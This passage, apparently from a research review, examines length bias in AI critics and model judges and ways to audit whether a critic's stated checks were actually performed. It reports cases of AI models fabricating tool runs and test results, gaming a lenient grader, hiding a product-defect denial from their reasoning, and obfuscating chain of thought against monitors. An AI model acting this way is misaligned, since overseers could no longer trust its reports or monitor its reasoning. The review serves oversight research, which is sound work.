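Neither study randomly assigned comment length, so the apparent effect of length may be due to something else. Long comments may describe larger problems that take more work to fix. In Sun and colleagues' data, a single tool wrote 19,549 of the 22,326 comments. It reviews all the changes to a file together and puts its comments at the end, so the programmer has to work out which lines they refer to. Tools that comment on a specific block of code led to more changes, and this difference in design may partly explain the advantage of concise comments.

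Acting on a comment doesn't prove that it was right, either. Cynthia and colleagues counted about 71% of comments as useful because a person had marked the thread as resolved or said that they had dealt with the issue. But people can mark a thread as resolved without changing anything. In the 470 discussions of unresolved comments that the researchers read, the most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the programmer had designed the code that way on purpose. So at least some programmers were judging the comments on their merits.

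Most of these comments ask for a change, and the work of making it gives the programmer a reason to question them. An approval creates no work, so programmers lack that reason to question it and could find a long approval reassuring even if they ignore a long complaint. None of the human studies here varied the length of an AI critic's approvals.

### Length as a sign of effort

People have some grounds for trusting longer reviews. In *On the peer review reports*, Maddi and Miotti (2023) compared the length of referees' reports with how often the published papers were later cited. They started with 58,093 publications and adjusted for factors such as the journal's impact, funding, discipline and year. In eight of nine statistical models, papers with longer reports received more citations. They interpret length as a rough measure of how many improvements a referee asked for.

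The relationship between longer reports and more citations applied to reports of 200 to 3,000 words. Below 200 words, length made no significant difference. The data can't show that longer reports caused the extra citations, since a promising paper might attract both a more detailed report and more readers. Maddi and Miotti also warn of selection bias, because referees may have added mainly their better reports to the database.

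Other evidence suggests that people's ratings of reviews depend partly on substance. Goldberg and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers sent out a fictitious medical manuscript with known flaws and asked editors to rate the reviews. Reviews that reported more of the flaws tended to get higher ratings. A longer critique can also be more useful because it points out more flaws that the reader can confirm, as the critiques studied by Saunders and colleagues and CriticGPT's comments did.

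A human referee who writes 750 words about a paper has probably spent longer on it than one who writes 250, so an editor with no time to reread the paper can reasonably treat length as a weak sign of care. The padding experiment shows how easily a person can fake that sign, but most referees have little reason to spend an hour doing so. An overseer who learned to trust long reviews from human colleagues, and does the same with an AI critic, would be applying a sensible habit to a writer that can add words with almost no effort.

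## How length affects model judges and the training of critics

A model judge often scores a critique before an overseer sees it. CriticGPT's search procedure used a reward model to choose one of 28 critiques, and Shao and colleagues used a second model to rate their proof critic's reasons. If the judge gives longer critiques higher scores, overseers will see more of them, and training will teach critics to write more of them.

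### Correcting for length

The best-known case of length bias comes from AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chat models. A tested model and a baseline model answer the same 805 instructions, and a GPT-4 judge compares each pair of answers. The tested model's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The judge tends to prefer longer answers, and AlpacaEval's designers didn't control for this at first because people showed a similar preference. Once the test became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their models' win rates by making answers longer.

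Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily instructions about length could change a model's win rate. They told models either to be as concise as possible or to answer "with as much detail as possible", and compared the resulting win rates before and after correcting for length.

| Model | Concise | Detailed | Concise, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
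|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (also the baseline) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It starts with a regression that predicts the judge's choices:

P(judge prefers the tested model) = logistic(M + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + D)

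M is the difference between the two models, ΔL is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of ΔL, and D accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. The weight φ measures how much length affects the result for a given model. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the regression, the researchers set ΔL to zero and recalculate the win rate.

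In an invented example, M is −0.2, φ is 0.8, D is zero, and the tested model's answers are longer by one standard deviation. The regression gives a win rate of logistic(−0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76) = 60%. With no length difference (ΔL = 0), the win rate falls to logistic(−0.2) = 45%, so the model won most comparisons only because its answers were longer.

Across 38 models, correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. That increase is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

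The correction also needs both long and short answers from each model. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and suggests asking models for longer or shorter answers when one kind is missing. A critic that always writes two pages would cause the same problem, because the regression couldn't separate the effect of its length from that of its quality.

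If a critic writes more because it found eight real faults instead of four, it deserves some of the credit it gets for length, and the length correction removes that credit too. The correction suits a judge whose preference for length is pure bias. Measuring how much of the preference is bias requires varying the length while holding the findings fixed, as Goldberg and colleagues did with padded peer reviews and Tapwal and colleagues with padded summaries.

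### Judges that grade critiques

In *MM-CRITIC*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested models as critics of answers to questions, most of which involved images. Each model judged whether an answer was correct and wrote a critique. GPT-4.1 then scored the critique from 0 to 10 against a reference critique that GPT-4o had written with access to the right answer. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to treat the reference as an 8.

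Zeng and colleagues found that models that wrote longer critiques tended to get higher scores, and no model whose critiques averaged under 1,000 on the paper's length scale scored above 8. They read this correlation off a chart of model averages and give no coefficient. The models also rank differently by critique score than by verdict accuracy.

| Critic | Verdicts that were right | Average critique score |
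|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90.0% | 7.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% | 8.51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 83.4% | 6.91 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.1% | 8.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82.9% | 8.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.8% | 6.47 |

The two Qwen models gave almost equally accurate verdicts, but the smaller one scored 1.3 points higher for its critiques. Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher score to the greater length of its critiques. They also say that longer critiques often contain fuller step-by-step reasoning, so part of the difference may reflect better critiques.

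Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, used a regression to try to separate length from quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 5, in 1,155 human peer reviews from three machine-learning conferences and 101 reviews from an AI reviewing system. The AI reviews averaged 3.50 and the human reviews 2.86. Adjusting for length and venue reduced the AI advantage from 0.65 to 0.17, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.31.

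I wouldn't rely on the 0.17. The regression, as printed, has one indicator for AI reviews and one for each of the three conferences, with the AI system as the reference venue. Every review falls under exactly one of these four indicators, so they always add up to one, and no data can separate the effect of AI authorship from the effect of venue. The estimate for length doesn't have this problem. It implies that a review twice as long scored about 0.25 points higher (0.36 × ln 2), so length could explain a good deal of the gap, but how much is unclear.

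The comparison has other weaknesses. The AI reviews covered different papers from the human reviews, and they came from a public showcase whose owners may have picked good examples. The judge also didn't have the papers, so it could reward a review for citing an equation but couldn't check whether the criticism of that equation was right.

In a small follow-up, the judge responded to more than length. For each of 35 papers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two reviews of about 250 words with similar amounts of specific detail. One focused on a concern that someone could test and refute, and the other on minor requests. The judge gave the review with the testable concern a higher score in 33 of the 35 pairs. However, models from the same family wrote and rated these reviews, and a testable concern can still be false.

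Adding criteria to the judge's instructions may not help much. Chen and colleagues had the judge rate nine qualities, such as evidence and handling of uncertainty, but the ratings mostly rose and fell together, with a single factor explaining 65% of their variation. Changing the judge made a large difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on only a third of the reviews when choosing among four labels for the style of reasoning. A critic trained to score well with one version of a judge may therefore score much worse with the next.

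### Reasoning attached to a wrong answer

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten models judge answers by Qwen3-8B, first alone and then with Qwen3-8B's reasoning. Despite the title, the main experiment compares reasoning with no reasoning, not long reasoning with short. The judges had to answer without first generating their own reasoning.

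On 500 factual questions, only 23% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. Tu and colleagues report the judges' errors as shares of all answers. Here they are as shares of the wrong and right answers:

| Judge | Wrong accepted, answer only | Wrong accepted, with reasoning | Right accepted, answer only | Right accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 75% | 85% |
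| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

The weaker judges accepted far more wrong answers when they could read the reasoning. In one example, Qwen3-8B misidentified the girl in a Green Day video and supported its answer with a coherent but false story, which weak judges accepted.

Seeing the reasoning seems to have made the stronger judges stricter without making them consistently better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although according to the paper they sometimes used the reasoning to judge better. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, but it accepted far fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones, and stricter judges do well on a test where three-quarters of the answers are wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the same acceptance rates would have lowered its accuracy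 from 81% to 74%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 would have gained about three points.

That suspicion also depended on which model wrote the reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both the answers and the reasoning, every judge accepted more answers, including wrong ones. The researchers suggest this happened because its reasoning looked more plausible.

Lengthening the reasoning could also lower a judge's acceptance rate. Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. With the sentences at the start, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91% to 61% and GPT-4o's from 49% to 18%. With the sentences at the end, the rates were 86% and 39%. Similarly, Cai and colleagues found that unrelated explanation-like text made judges slightly less likely to accept an answer.

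### Longer arguments persuade models

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, found that empty text could be persuasive. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly and had a second model argue for a wrong answer. In most of their tests, longer arguments changed more of the first model's answers, though not every increase in length had this effect.

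To find out why, the researchers used one pair of small models, with Hunyuan-7B arguing and Qwen2.5-7B answering. Hunyuan's message could include its thinking text, which averaged 362 tokens, and they replaced that text with substitutes.

| Sent along with the argument | Answers changed to the wrong option |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Hunyuan's own thinking text | 65.8% |
| Blank padding tokens, same length | 62.3% |
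| Random tokens, same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking text on the same question | 32.4% |

Blank padding was nearly as persuasive as the real thinking text, and its effect grew with length, from 47% at 20 tokens to 68% at 1,000. Content still mattered, since adding another model's thinking text made the argument less persuasive than adding nothing. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory reasoning.

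Blank tokens helped in this study, while irrelevant sentences hurt in the one by Tu and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks and models, and a sentence about the Earth's orbit is a visible flaw in an argument, while blank tokens may not be. A critic trained against a judge would probably learn padding that the judge doesn't notice, such as restating its conclusion in new words.

Judges can be made harder to persuade. Models that thought before answering changed their answers about 10 points less often when the argument came with thinking text. Telling the model to look for unsupported claims also helped, although the researchers warn that this could make a model reject good arguments. Weakening the length bias alone isn't enough, since Mukherjee and Sitaram did this inside their judges without bringing the judges' choices closer to people's.

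### Three things to reward

Developers can reward a critic for the right verdict, for a critique that a judge or a person rates highly, or for reasons that hold up when checked. Suppose the averaging function lacks its empty-list lines, so that "incorrect" is the right verdict, and the judge that rates critiques favours length. These are the rewards that four invented critiques would get:

| Critique | Right verdict | High rating | Sound reasons |
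|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect. It divides by zero on an empty list." | Full | Medium | Full |
| "Incorrect. It gives the wrong average for negative numbers." | Full | Medium | None |
| Two pages that elaborate on the false claim about negative numbers | Full | High | None |
| "Incorrect. It divides by zero on an empty list", from a critic that rejected the code because a comment called it a draft | Full | Medium | Full |

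A critic rewarded only for its verdict can give any reasons for it, so Shao and colleagues added a separate score for the reasons. Even unscored reasons may change during training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model to produce safe-looking outputs can also make its reasoning look safe. But according to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), training on right answers can make reasoning easier to monitor, though allowing longer texts during training may reduce this benefit even when it improves performance.

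Rewarding high ratings pushes critics towards whatever the rater likes, which may include length. The rater also can't check a critic's claims about its own conduct. Zhu and colleagues found a related problem with preference training, after which raters caught fewer wrong answers. Penalising reasons that look bad carries a similar risk. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that a model may learn to hide problematic reasoning and keep the behaviour, although earlier studies disagree about how often this happens.

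Rewarding sound reasons rules out the false claim about negative numbers, however long the critique is. But the first and last critiques in the table are identical, though only the first is faithful. A reward computed from the code, the verdict and the critique must give both the same score.

### Decision certificates

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, developed a way to reward sound reasons without a human-written explanation to compare them with. They treat each critique as a "decision certificate", an argument that should justify its verdict, and score it from 0 to 1 on three qualities:

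- **Soundness:** a model checks each claim against the work and checks whether each conclusion follows. A conclusion scores no higher than the weakest claim it rests on.
- **Coverage:** another model, which hasn't seen the critique, lists up to six issues that should affect the verdict. The critique gets credit for the ones it addresses. One claim can't earn credit for two issues.
- **Decision support:** the verified claims have to be enough to justify the verdict. Criteria that the critique leaves open count against it.

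The overall score is the cube root of the three multiplied together, so a critique can't make up for false claims by covering more issues.

In one of the paper's examples, two critiques compare answers to the question of how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A correctly gave 6.62 hours, while response B divided where it should have multiplied and got about five minutes. Both critiques preferred A, but one called B's five minutes "factually correct" and preferred A for its presentation. That critique scored 0.232 for soundness, 0.5 for coverage and 1 for decision support, or 0.488 overall. The critique that identified the error scored 0.981.

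The scoring gives critics a reason to write more, up to a point. For code, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. If a critique establishes only that A is more correct, the other three criteria might all favour B, so the margin in favour of A is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. Sun and colleagues rescale this to a decision-support score of (1 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.40. Showing that A also follows the instructions better raises the score to 0.65. Repeating the point about correctness adds nothing, and a false claim lowers the soundness score. This is a better incentive than a judge's general preference for length, though a critic could still add arguments about minor criteria that played no part in its verdict.

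To train a judge, the researchers sampled eight critiques for each pair of responses and taught the model to prefer the best to the worst. They always ranked critiques with a right verdict above those with a wrong one. When all eight verdicts were right, they ranked the critiques by the scores for their reasons.

| Test | Model | Trained on verdicts only | Trained with certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
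| RM-Bench | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 67.0% |
| RM-Bench | Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | Qwen3-8B | 48.3% | 52.0% |

The reasoning also improved. The share of critiques whose conclusion didn't follow fell from 21.5% to 3.3%. Claims of correctness without concrete evidence remained common, falling only from 35% to 25%.

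The researchers also edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then checked whether the critique changed with it. The share of critiques that updated their assessment rose with the training, from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B.

The weakest part of the method is probably the list of issues, which GPT-4o-mini wrote. In a comparison with 500 human-annotated examples, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the issues that people had identified, and about a third of the issues it listed matched theirs. A critic trained on this coverage score therefore learns to raise the issues that GPT-4o-mini would raise. Both trained models are also small, and the experiments cover only choices between two responses.

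### Rewarding informative reasoning

Another approach rewards reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict, whether or not the reasons are true. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for models that solve problems, but it would also work for a critic's thinking text and verdict.

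With x for the prompt, z for the reasoning and o for the output, the model writes 16 reasoning texts for the same prompt, and the reward for one of them is based on

log π(o | z, x) − log [average of π(o | z′, x) over all 16 texts z′]

Suppose one reasoning text finds the empty-list fault and the critic then gives "incorrect" a probability of 0.9. If the average probability after all 16 texts is 0.6, that text's value is ln(0.9 / 0.6) = 0.41. If every text leads to 0.9, the value is zero, so even careful and honest reasoning scores zero on an easy function where the critic always reaches the same verdict.

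The researchers tested the reward in settings where models could cheat. In one, a maths grader accepted any negative number as correct. On a problem about melting snowballs, a model trained on that grader reached 1/2 in its reasoning but answered −50. A monitor that read only the reasoning detected no problem. With the new reward, the model reached 1/2 in its reasoning and gave that as its answer. The right answer was 1/5, so the training had made the answer consistent with the reasoning but not correct.

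The reward also kept monitors accurate on a coding task, where the model gradually stopped cheating. It helped less on a task of translating mathematics into a formal language.

In an experiment directly relevant to length, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason briefly, then applied the new reward with a penalty that limited how far the model's answers could drift. GPT-5-mini scored coverage, or how much of the reasoning needed to reproduce the answer was present.

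| Version of the model | Median reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 886 | 45% | 0.89 |
| Trained to be brief | 256 | 46% | 0.74 |
| New reward, strong penalty | 341 | 47% | 0.81 |
| New reward, weak penalty | 598 | 46% | 0.86 |

Shortening the reasoning did not reduce accuracy, but it removed steps that a reader would need. Most of these steps returned as the reasoning got longer. This is some of the better evidence that longer reasoning can give an overseer more information. It would be stronger if people rather than a model had scored coverage, because a model judge may favour long texts, and Anwar and colleagues note that volume alone can raise the score. The reward also doesn't always lengthen reasoning. When they used it on Qwen3-32B in a different experiment, the average length fell from 553 tokens to between 226 and 374.

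### Faithful or only consistent?

Decision certificates reward a critique for being consistent with the work and with the verdict. The test with edited responses shows that the trained critics' stated reasons follow changes in the work, but a critic that picked its verdict for some other reason and then read the work carefully to justify it would also pass. Sun and colleagues say their analyses don't establish that the stated reasons reflect how the model reached its decision.

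The information reward comes closer to faithfulness in one respect. It compares the model's output probabilities after different reasoning texts, so it favours a model whose output depends on what it has written. This covers part of the second claim in "faithful", that the verdict depended on the checks. But the output may depend on a single sentence, so a critic could earn the reward by writing "this is incorrect" in its thinking text and following it with invented checks. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that an after-the-fact explanation, or a copy of part of the output, can also be informative in their sense. They didn't see models just copying their outputs, but they found anecdotal signs that the reward can encourage hidden codes, which the model could use but a human reader couldn't understand.

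Making a model consistent can still change what it does. In another experiment, a customer-service model had learned to deny a product defect and keep the denial out of its reasoning. It denied the defect in 76% of test conversations, but disclosed it every time after training with the information reward and a penalty on drift. Similar training might lead a critic to start rejecting work when its thinking text notes a fault that its verdict had ignored.

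Neither reward tests whether a critic performed the checks it claims to have done. Sun and colleagues partly avoid this problem by prompting for observations that someone can check against the responses, and "I ran the tests" isn't one. With the information reward, an invented test run that ends in "all tests passed" predicts the verdict "correct" as well as a real one.

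## How to find out whether a stated check was performed

An overseer can't tell from reading a critique whether the critic ran the tests, but a computer can record a test run. Other checks leave less evidence. The four checks in the critique of the averaging function each leave a different kind, which limits what an overseer can find out.

| Stated check | Trace | Audit | What a pass shows | What it misses |
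|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ran the tests" | A log entry | Find the run in a log that the critic didn't write | The tests ran and gave this result | Whether the tests cover the fault that matters |
| "Traced the input 2, 4, 9 and got 5" | A calculation that anyone can repeat | Redo it | The stated result is right | Whether the critic worked it out or copied it |
| "Read the specification" | A quoted passage, if the critic gives one | Find the passage and compare it with the claim | The passage exists and supports the claim | Whether the critic read the rest |
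| "Considered the empty list" | Nothing outside the model | Plant that fault in many functions | How often the critic catches it | What happened in this review |

These audits test only whether the critic performed its checks. Testing whether the verdict depended on those checks requires editing the critic's written steps.

### Tool runs and their logs

A log is good evidence only if the critic didn't write it. When a model runs a command, it writes a request, and a separate program called the harness executes the command and records the output. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real programming sessions. An overseer could use the same basic method. If a claim names a file or a command, the overseer could search the log for that name. If the agent claims that it left a file alone, the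 overseer could look for any entry that touches it. Rules like these settled 45% of the claims, and a model judged most of the others.

The reports mentioned only about one in eleven logged actions, so a critic may well have run tests that its critique leaves out. The reports also resembled the agent's original plan more closely as the work departed from it. A critic that planned to run tests and then skipped them might therefore still report running them.

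Sometimes an invented run is partly caused by the harness. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs in which 13 models had given wrong answers, and found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of them, depending on the model. No tool ran in 469 of the commercial models' wrong runs. In 462 of those, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in the same response. The harness accepted the final answer and stopped before the tool could run, so the answer contained the result the model expected. A critic in such a harness could report passing tests after requesting a run that never happened.

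Signed receipts make an invented run easier to catch. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a harness that issues a receipt for every tool call and signs it with a key the model can't access. Each receipt contains the tool's name, the time, and short codes computed from the input and the output. If a critique cites a receipt that doesn't exist, the critic made up the run. The overseer should also check that nobody changed the function after the run, because a receipt for the test command doesn't necessarily identify the version of the code it tested.

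A missing log entry is harder to interpret. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's signed log lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The signature is valid, but it can't show that the log is complete. In the same case, a storage migration had destroyed an hour of a server's log, so nobody could tell whether the agent had permission to send one of the emails. A log with no test run refutes a critic's claim to have run the tests only if the log covers every way the critic could have run them.

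Even a complete log can be wrong, because a tool can report a false result. In an experiment in *Hearsay* (2026), a small program reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the log. Comparison with an independent record, built from the operating system's trace, revealed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred and produced no false alarms in 14 controls. A critic that wrote "the tests passed" after such a run would be honestly reporting the result it had seen.

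Incomplete output causes a similar problem. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that a program can detect inventions that leave a trace in the tool's output, but largely misses conclusions based on truncated data, because those conclusions match what the agent received. If the harness cuts off a test report after twenty passes and the twenty-first test failed, the log will support the critic's claim that everything passed.

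The overseer should therefore confirm that the command ran and also read its output. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) sorts agents' checks by whether the output exposes an error, supports a pass or gives no usable result. A test run that times out gives no usable result. A check that a file exists can support a pass only on the file's existence.

Once overseers have found the evidence, sending it back to the critic may help. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model made unsupported final claims in 33 of 512 cases, and a Gemma model made none. The Qwen model corrected all 33 when given evidence against them, but changed none when given a response with no information.

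### Calculations and quotations

Anyone can redo the trace of 2, 4, 9 and confirm the result, but that doesn't show that the critic worked it out. The critique calls 5 the expected result, so the critic may have known the answer in advance and copied it. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it worked backwards from a user's suggested answer.

Written steps give the overseer more to check. In one transcript from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic rejected a correct program after tracing it line by line and getting −1 where the right output was 3. The trace skipped a line that reduces a counter, and the critic repeated it even after the model that wrote the program pointed out the omission. A reader could find the mistake by comparing the trace with the code, though running the program would show the correct output faster. The longer critique is useful here because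 "I traced the code and got −1" alone would not have shown where the critic went wrong.

The best evidence that a critic read a document is a quotation with its location. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* distinguishes a citation, which is a pointer that the model asserts, from a receipt, which is a pointer that someone else can verify against a fixed copy of the file. (These receipts differ from the signed ones, which record tool calls.) An overseer who has the version the critic used can check "Line 12 requires zero for an empty list" but not "I read the specification." Even a correct quotation doesn't show that the critic read the rest of the document.

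The paper's case for receipts draws on the session in which Claude Fable 5 mixed accurate tables with invented statements. The model made up an account of a script, claimed that the user's study had no test involving long chains of documents, and wrote a hostile review based on a set-up it hadn't verified. Someone who spot-checked only the tables would have found them accurate and might then have trusted everything else, which is why an overseer should check different kinds of statements separately. This was a single session, chosen as a case study because something had gone wrong, so it can't show how often this happens.

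Automatic matching also makes errors. The grader in the same paper sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" when the reference answer was "$8.4 million". A program that searches a specification for a critic's quotations could likewise reject a real quotation because of a line break.

A heading doesn't show that the work it describes was done. *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints* (2026) gave models a seven-step checking procedure and scored the format of their replies separately from how the models handled the task. A reply passed on format if it had at least one section of the required kind, however many of the steps the model had carried out. A critic could similarly add a section called "Edge cases" without considering any edge cases.

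### Planted faults

"I considered the empty list" leaves nothing for an overseer to look up, and most overseers can't probe the critic's activations. What they can test is whether the critic notices when the function fails on an empty list. The test goes like this:

1. Choose a fault that the stated check would catch and the critic's other checks would miss. For the empty list, delete the two lines that handle it and make sure that no test covers that case.
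2. Make a matched clean copy with a harmless edit of similar size, such as changing "if not numbers" to "if len(numbers) == 0". Otherwise, the critic might react only to signs of editing.
3. Have the critic review both copies in separate sessions, and repeat this with many functions.
4. Among the reviews that mention the check, count how often the critic rejects the faulty copies because of the fault, and how often it rejects the clean copies for the same reason.

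If D is the detection rate on faulty copies and F is the false-alarm rate on clean ones, a rough estimate of how often the critic performed the check is

share performed ≈ (D − F) / (1 − F)

The formula assumes that the critic always catches the fault when it performs the check, and that when it skips the check, it reports the fault only as often as it does on clean copies. The estimate is too low if the critic sometimes considers the empty list and gets it wrong, and too high if the critic can find the fault another way.

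Unless a test includes copies without planted errors, it can't distinguish a careful critic from one that complains about everything. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the best may have scored higher partly because it objected more readily. Together the reviewers caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A critic's claim to have checked for missing information may therefore need a separate test.

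*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did include clean copies, and found that false alarms depend heavily on the type of check. On machine-learning papers, 67% of the leading systems' objections to the mathematics were clearly false, compared with 3% of their general objections across the two fields in the study. The formula above needs the false-alarm rate per clean copy, not per objection, since the rate per objection also depends on how many objections a system makes. A more structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false objections from 12 to 9, but it also cut total objections from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%.

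Each stated check also needs its own planted faults, because a critic that catches most arithmetic errors may still not read specifications. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) found that detection rates differed widely between kinds of fault, which the overall rate concealed. *ScientistCrew* (2026) offers a good model for testing a critic's claim to have read something. It changed "not significant at 20% noise" to "significant at every noise rate", and swapped citations so that sentences cited papers that didn't support them. The altered sentences read well, so a critic has to compare them with the results or the cited papers to find the faults.

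Critics also vary from one run to the next. *To Err Is Human* (2025) planted 90 mistakes in 15 copies of papers and ran its checker three times on each copy. An overseer should also run a critic three times before concluding that it can't catch a fault.

### The averaging function, check by check

Suppose an overseer runs planted-fault tests on the critic that approved the averaging function. Each test uses 100 faulty copies and 100 clean ones, and every critique mentions the check being tested. In each test, the critic wrongly rejects 10 of the clean copies (the rates here are invented).

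| Stated check | Planted fault | Faulty copies caught | Estimated share performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the specification | The specification asks for "None" instead of zero for an empty list | 82 | 80% |
| Traced 2, 4, 9 | The function divides by one less than the length, so the trace gives 7.5 | 91 | 90% |
| Ran the tests | Another file replaces Python's "sum" with a version that skips the last number | 28 | 20% |
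| Considered the empty list | The two lines are missing, and no test covers them | 64 | 60% |

For the specification, the estimate is (0.82 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.80. The overseer then checks the original review against the harness's complete log and finds that the critic opened the specification before giving its verdict but never ran a test.

The statement about the specification is accurate at least in that the critic opened the file. If the critic can also point to the line that requires zero for an empty list, the overseer has some evidence that the critic used what it read.

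The arithmetic in the trace is right, so the statement is true of the function. It probably also describes something the critic did, but the 90% may be too high, because a critic could notice the wrong divisor by reading the line without tracing any numbers.

The critic's claim that it "ran the tests" is false. The planted-fault result suggests that the critic often makes this claim falsely, since it claimed to have run the tests in all 100 cases but caught the altered "sum" in only 28. The log is much better evidence about this review, but the planted-fault test is more useful for critics whose logs the overseer can't see.

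It is still unclear whether the critic considered the empty list, as it stated. It considers that case in perhaps 60% of its reviews. The overseer can call the function on an empty list and see that it returns zero, but that doesn't show whether the critic considered the case.

The verdict is still right, even though one of the four statements is false and another has no direct support. If the overseer needs only this function, running the tests now is enough. If they plan to keep using this critic, they should stop giving it credit for saying it ran the tests unless a log confirms it.

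### Checks that are narrower than they sound

A critic can perform a check and still overstate what it shows. Suppose the averaging function used Python's whole-number division, which drops any fraction. Tracing it on 2, 4 and 9 would still give 5, but the average of 1 and 2 would be 1 instead of 1.5. The critic's statement about the trace would be true even though the function was wrong.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* looked at how judges reach verdicts on work by stronger models. One model, the proposer, solved a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged the solution, in some cases after reading a critic's comments. Claude Opus then reviewed the judges' written reasoning and sorted it into four modes:

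- **Verification:** the judge does its own work.
- **Shortcut:** the judge relies on what a debater has said.
- **Borrowed framing:** the judge accepts the proposer's rule or expected behaviour and checks the solution against that instead of against the problem.
- **Rationalisation:** the judge builds a plausible argument for a wrong verdict.

Borrowed framing appeared in 89% to 100% of the cases where judges wrongly approved solutions to logic puzzles. On programming problems, 35% to 70% of wrong approvals came from judges that ran only the test cases a debater had supplied. Such a judge could truthfully report that every case it tried had passed. At least two-thirds of wrong rejections, by contrast, involved rationalisation.

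One problem in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) asked for a tree with a given number of points, n, and a given total, s, for the sizes of its branches. The proposer's program used n as the minimum total, but the correct minimum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge worked through the problem's examples and one trivial case, produced a table full of ticks, and approved the program. The reviewing model called this "verification theater". When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3, saw that the total had to be at least 5, and rejected the program. The paper explains that the judge had at first checked details within the proposer's view of the problem without testing that view.

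Another judge, gpt-oss-20B, invented a check. A critic had correctly warned that a program failed for n = 0. The judge claimed in a table that the program had a special case for zero and printed 1, but it had no such case and printed 4. The judge gave its verdict with 99% confidence. Running the program once would have exposed the error.

Judges sometimes did less checking of their own when they had a critic's comments to read. When gpt-oss-20B reached the right verdict, it had done its own verification 67% to 82% of the time without a critic's comments, but only 16% to 31% of the time with them. Qwen3.5-35B, a stronger judge, stayed at 94% or above in every condition. These figures come from one reviewing model's labels, which no human checked. The labels also depend on what the judges wrote, so a convincing account of a check that never happened could count as verification.

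A judge may also answer a narrower question than the overseer intended. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave four small and mid-sized models worked solutions to school maths problems and asked whether each answer followed. Some solutions were intact, and others lacked a required step or contained an invented fact.

| Judge | Intact solutions rejected | Rejected with a step missing | Rejected with an invented fact |
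|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

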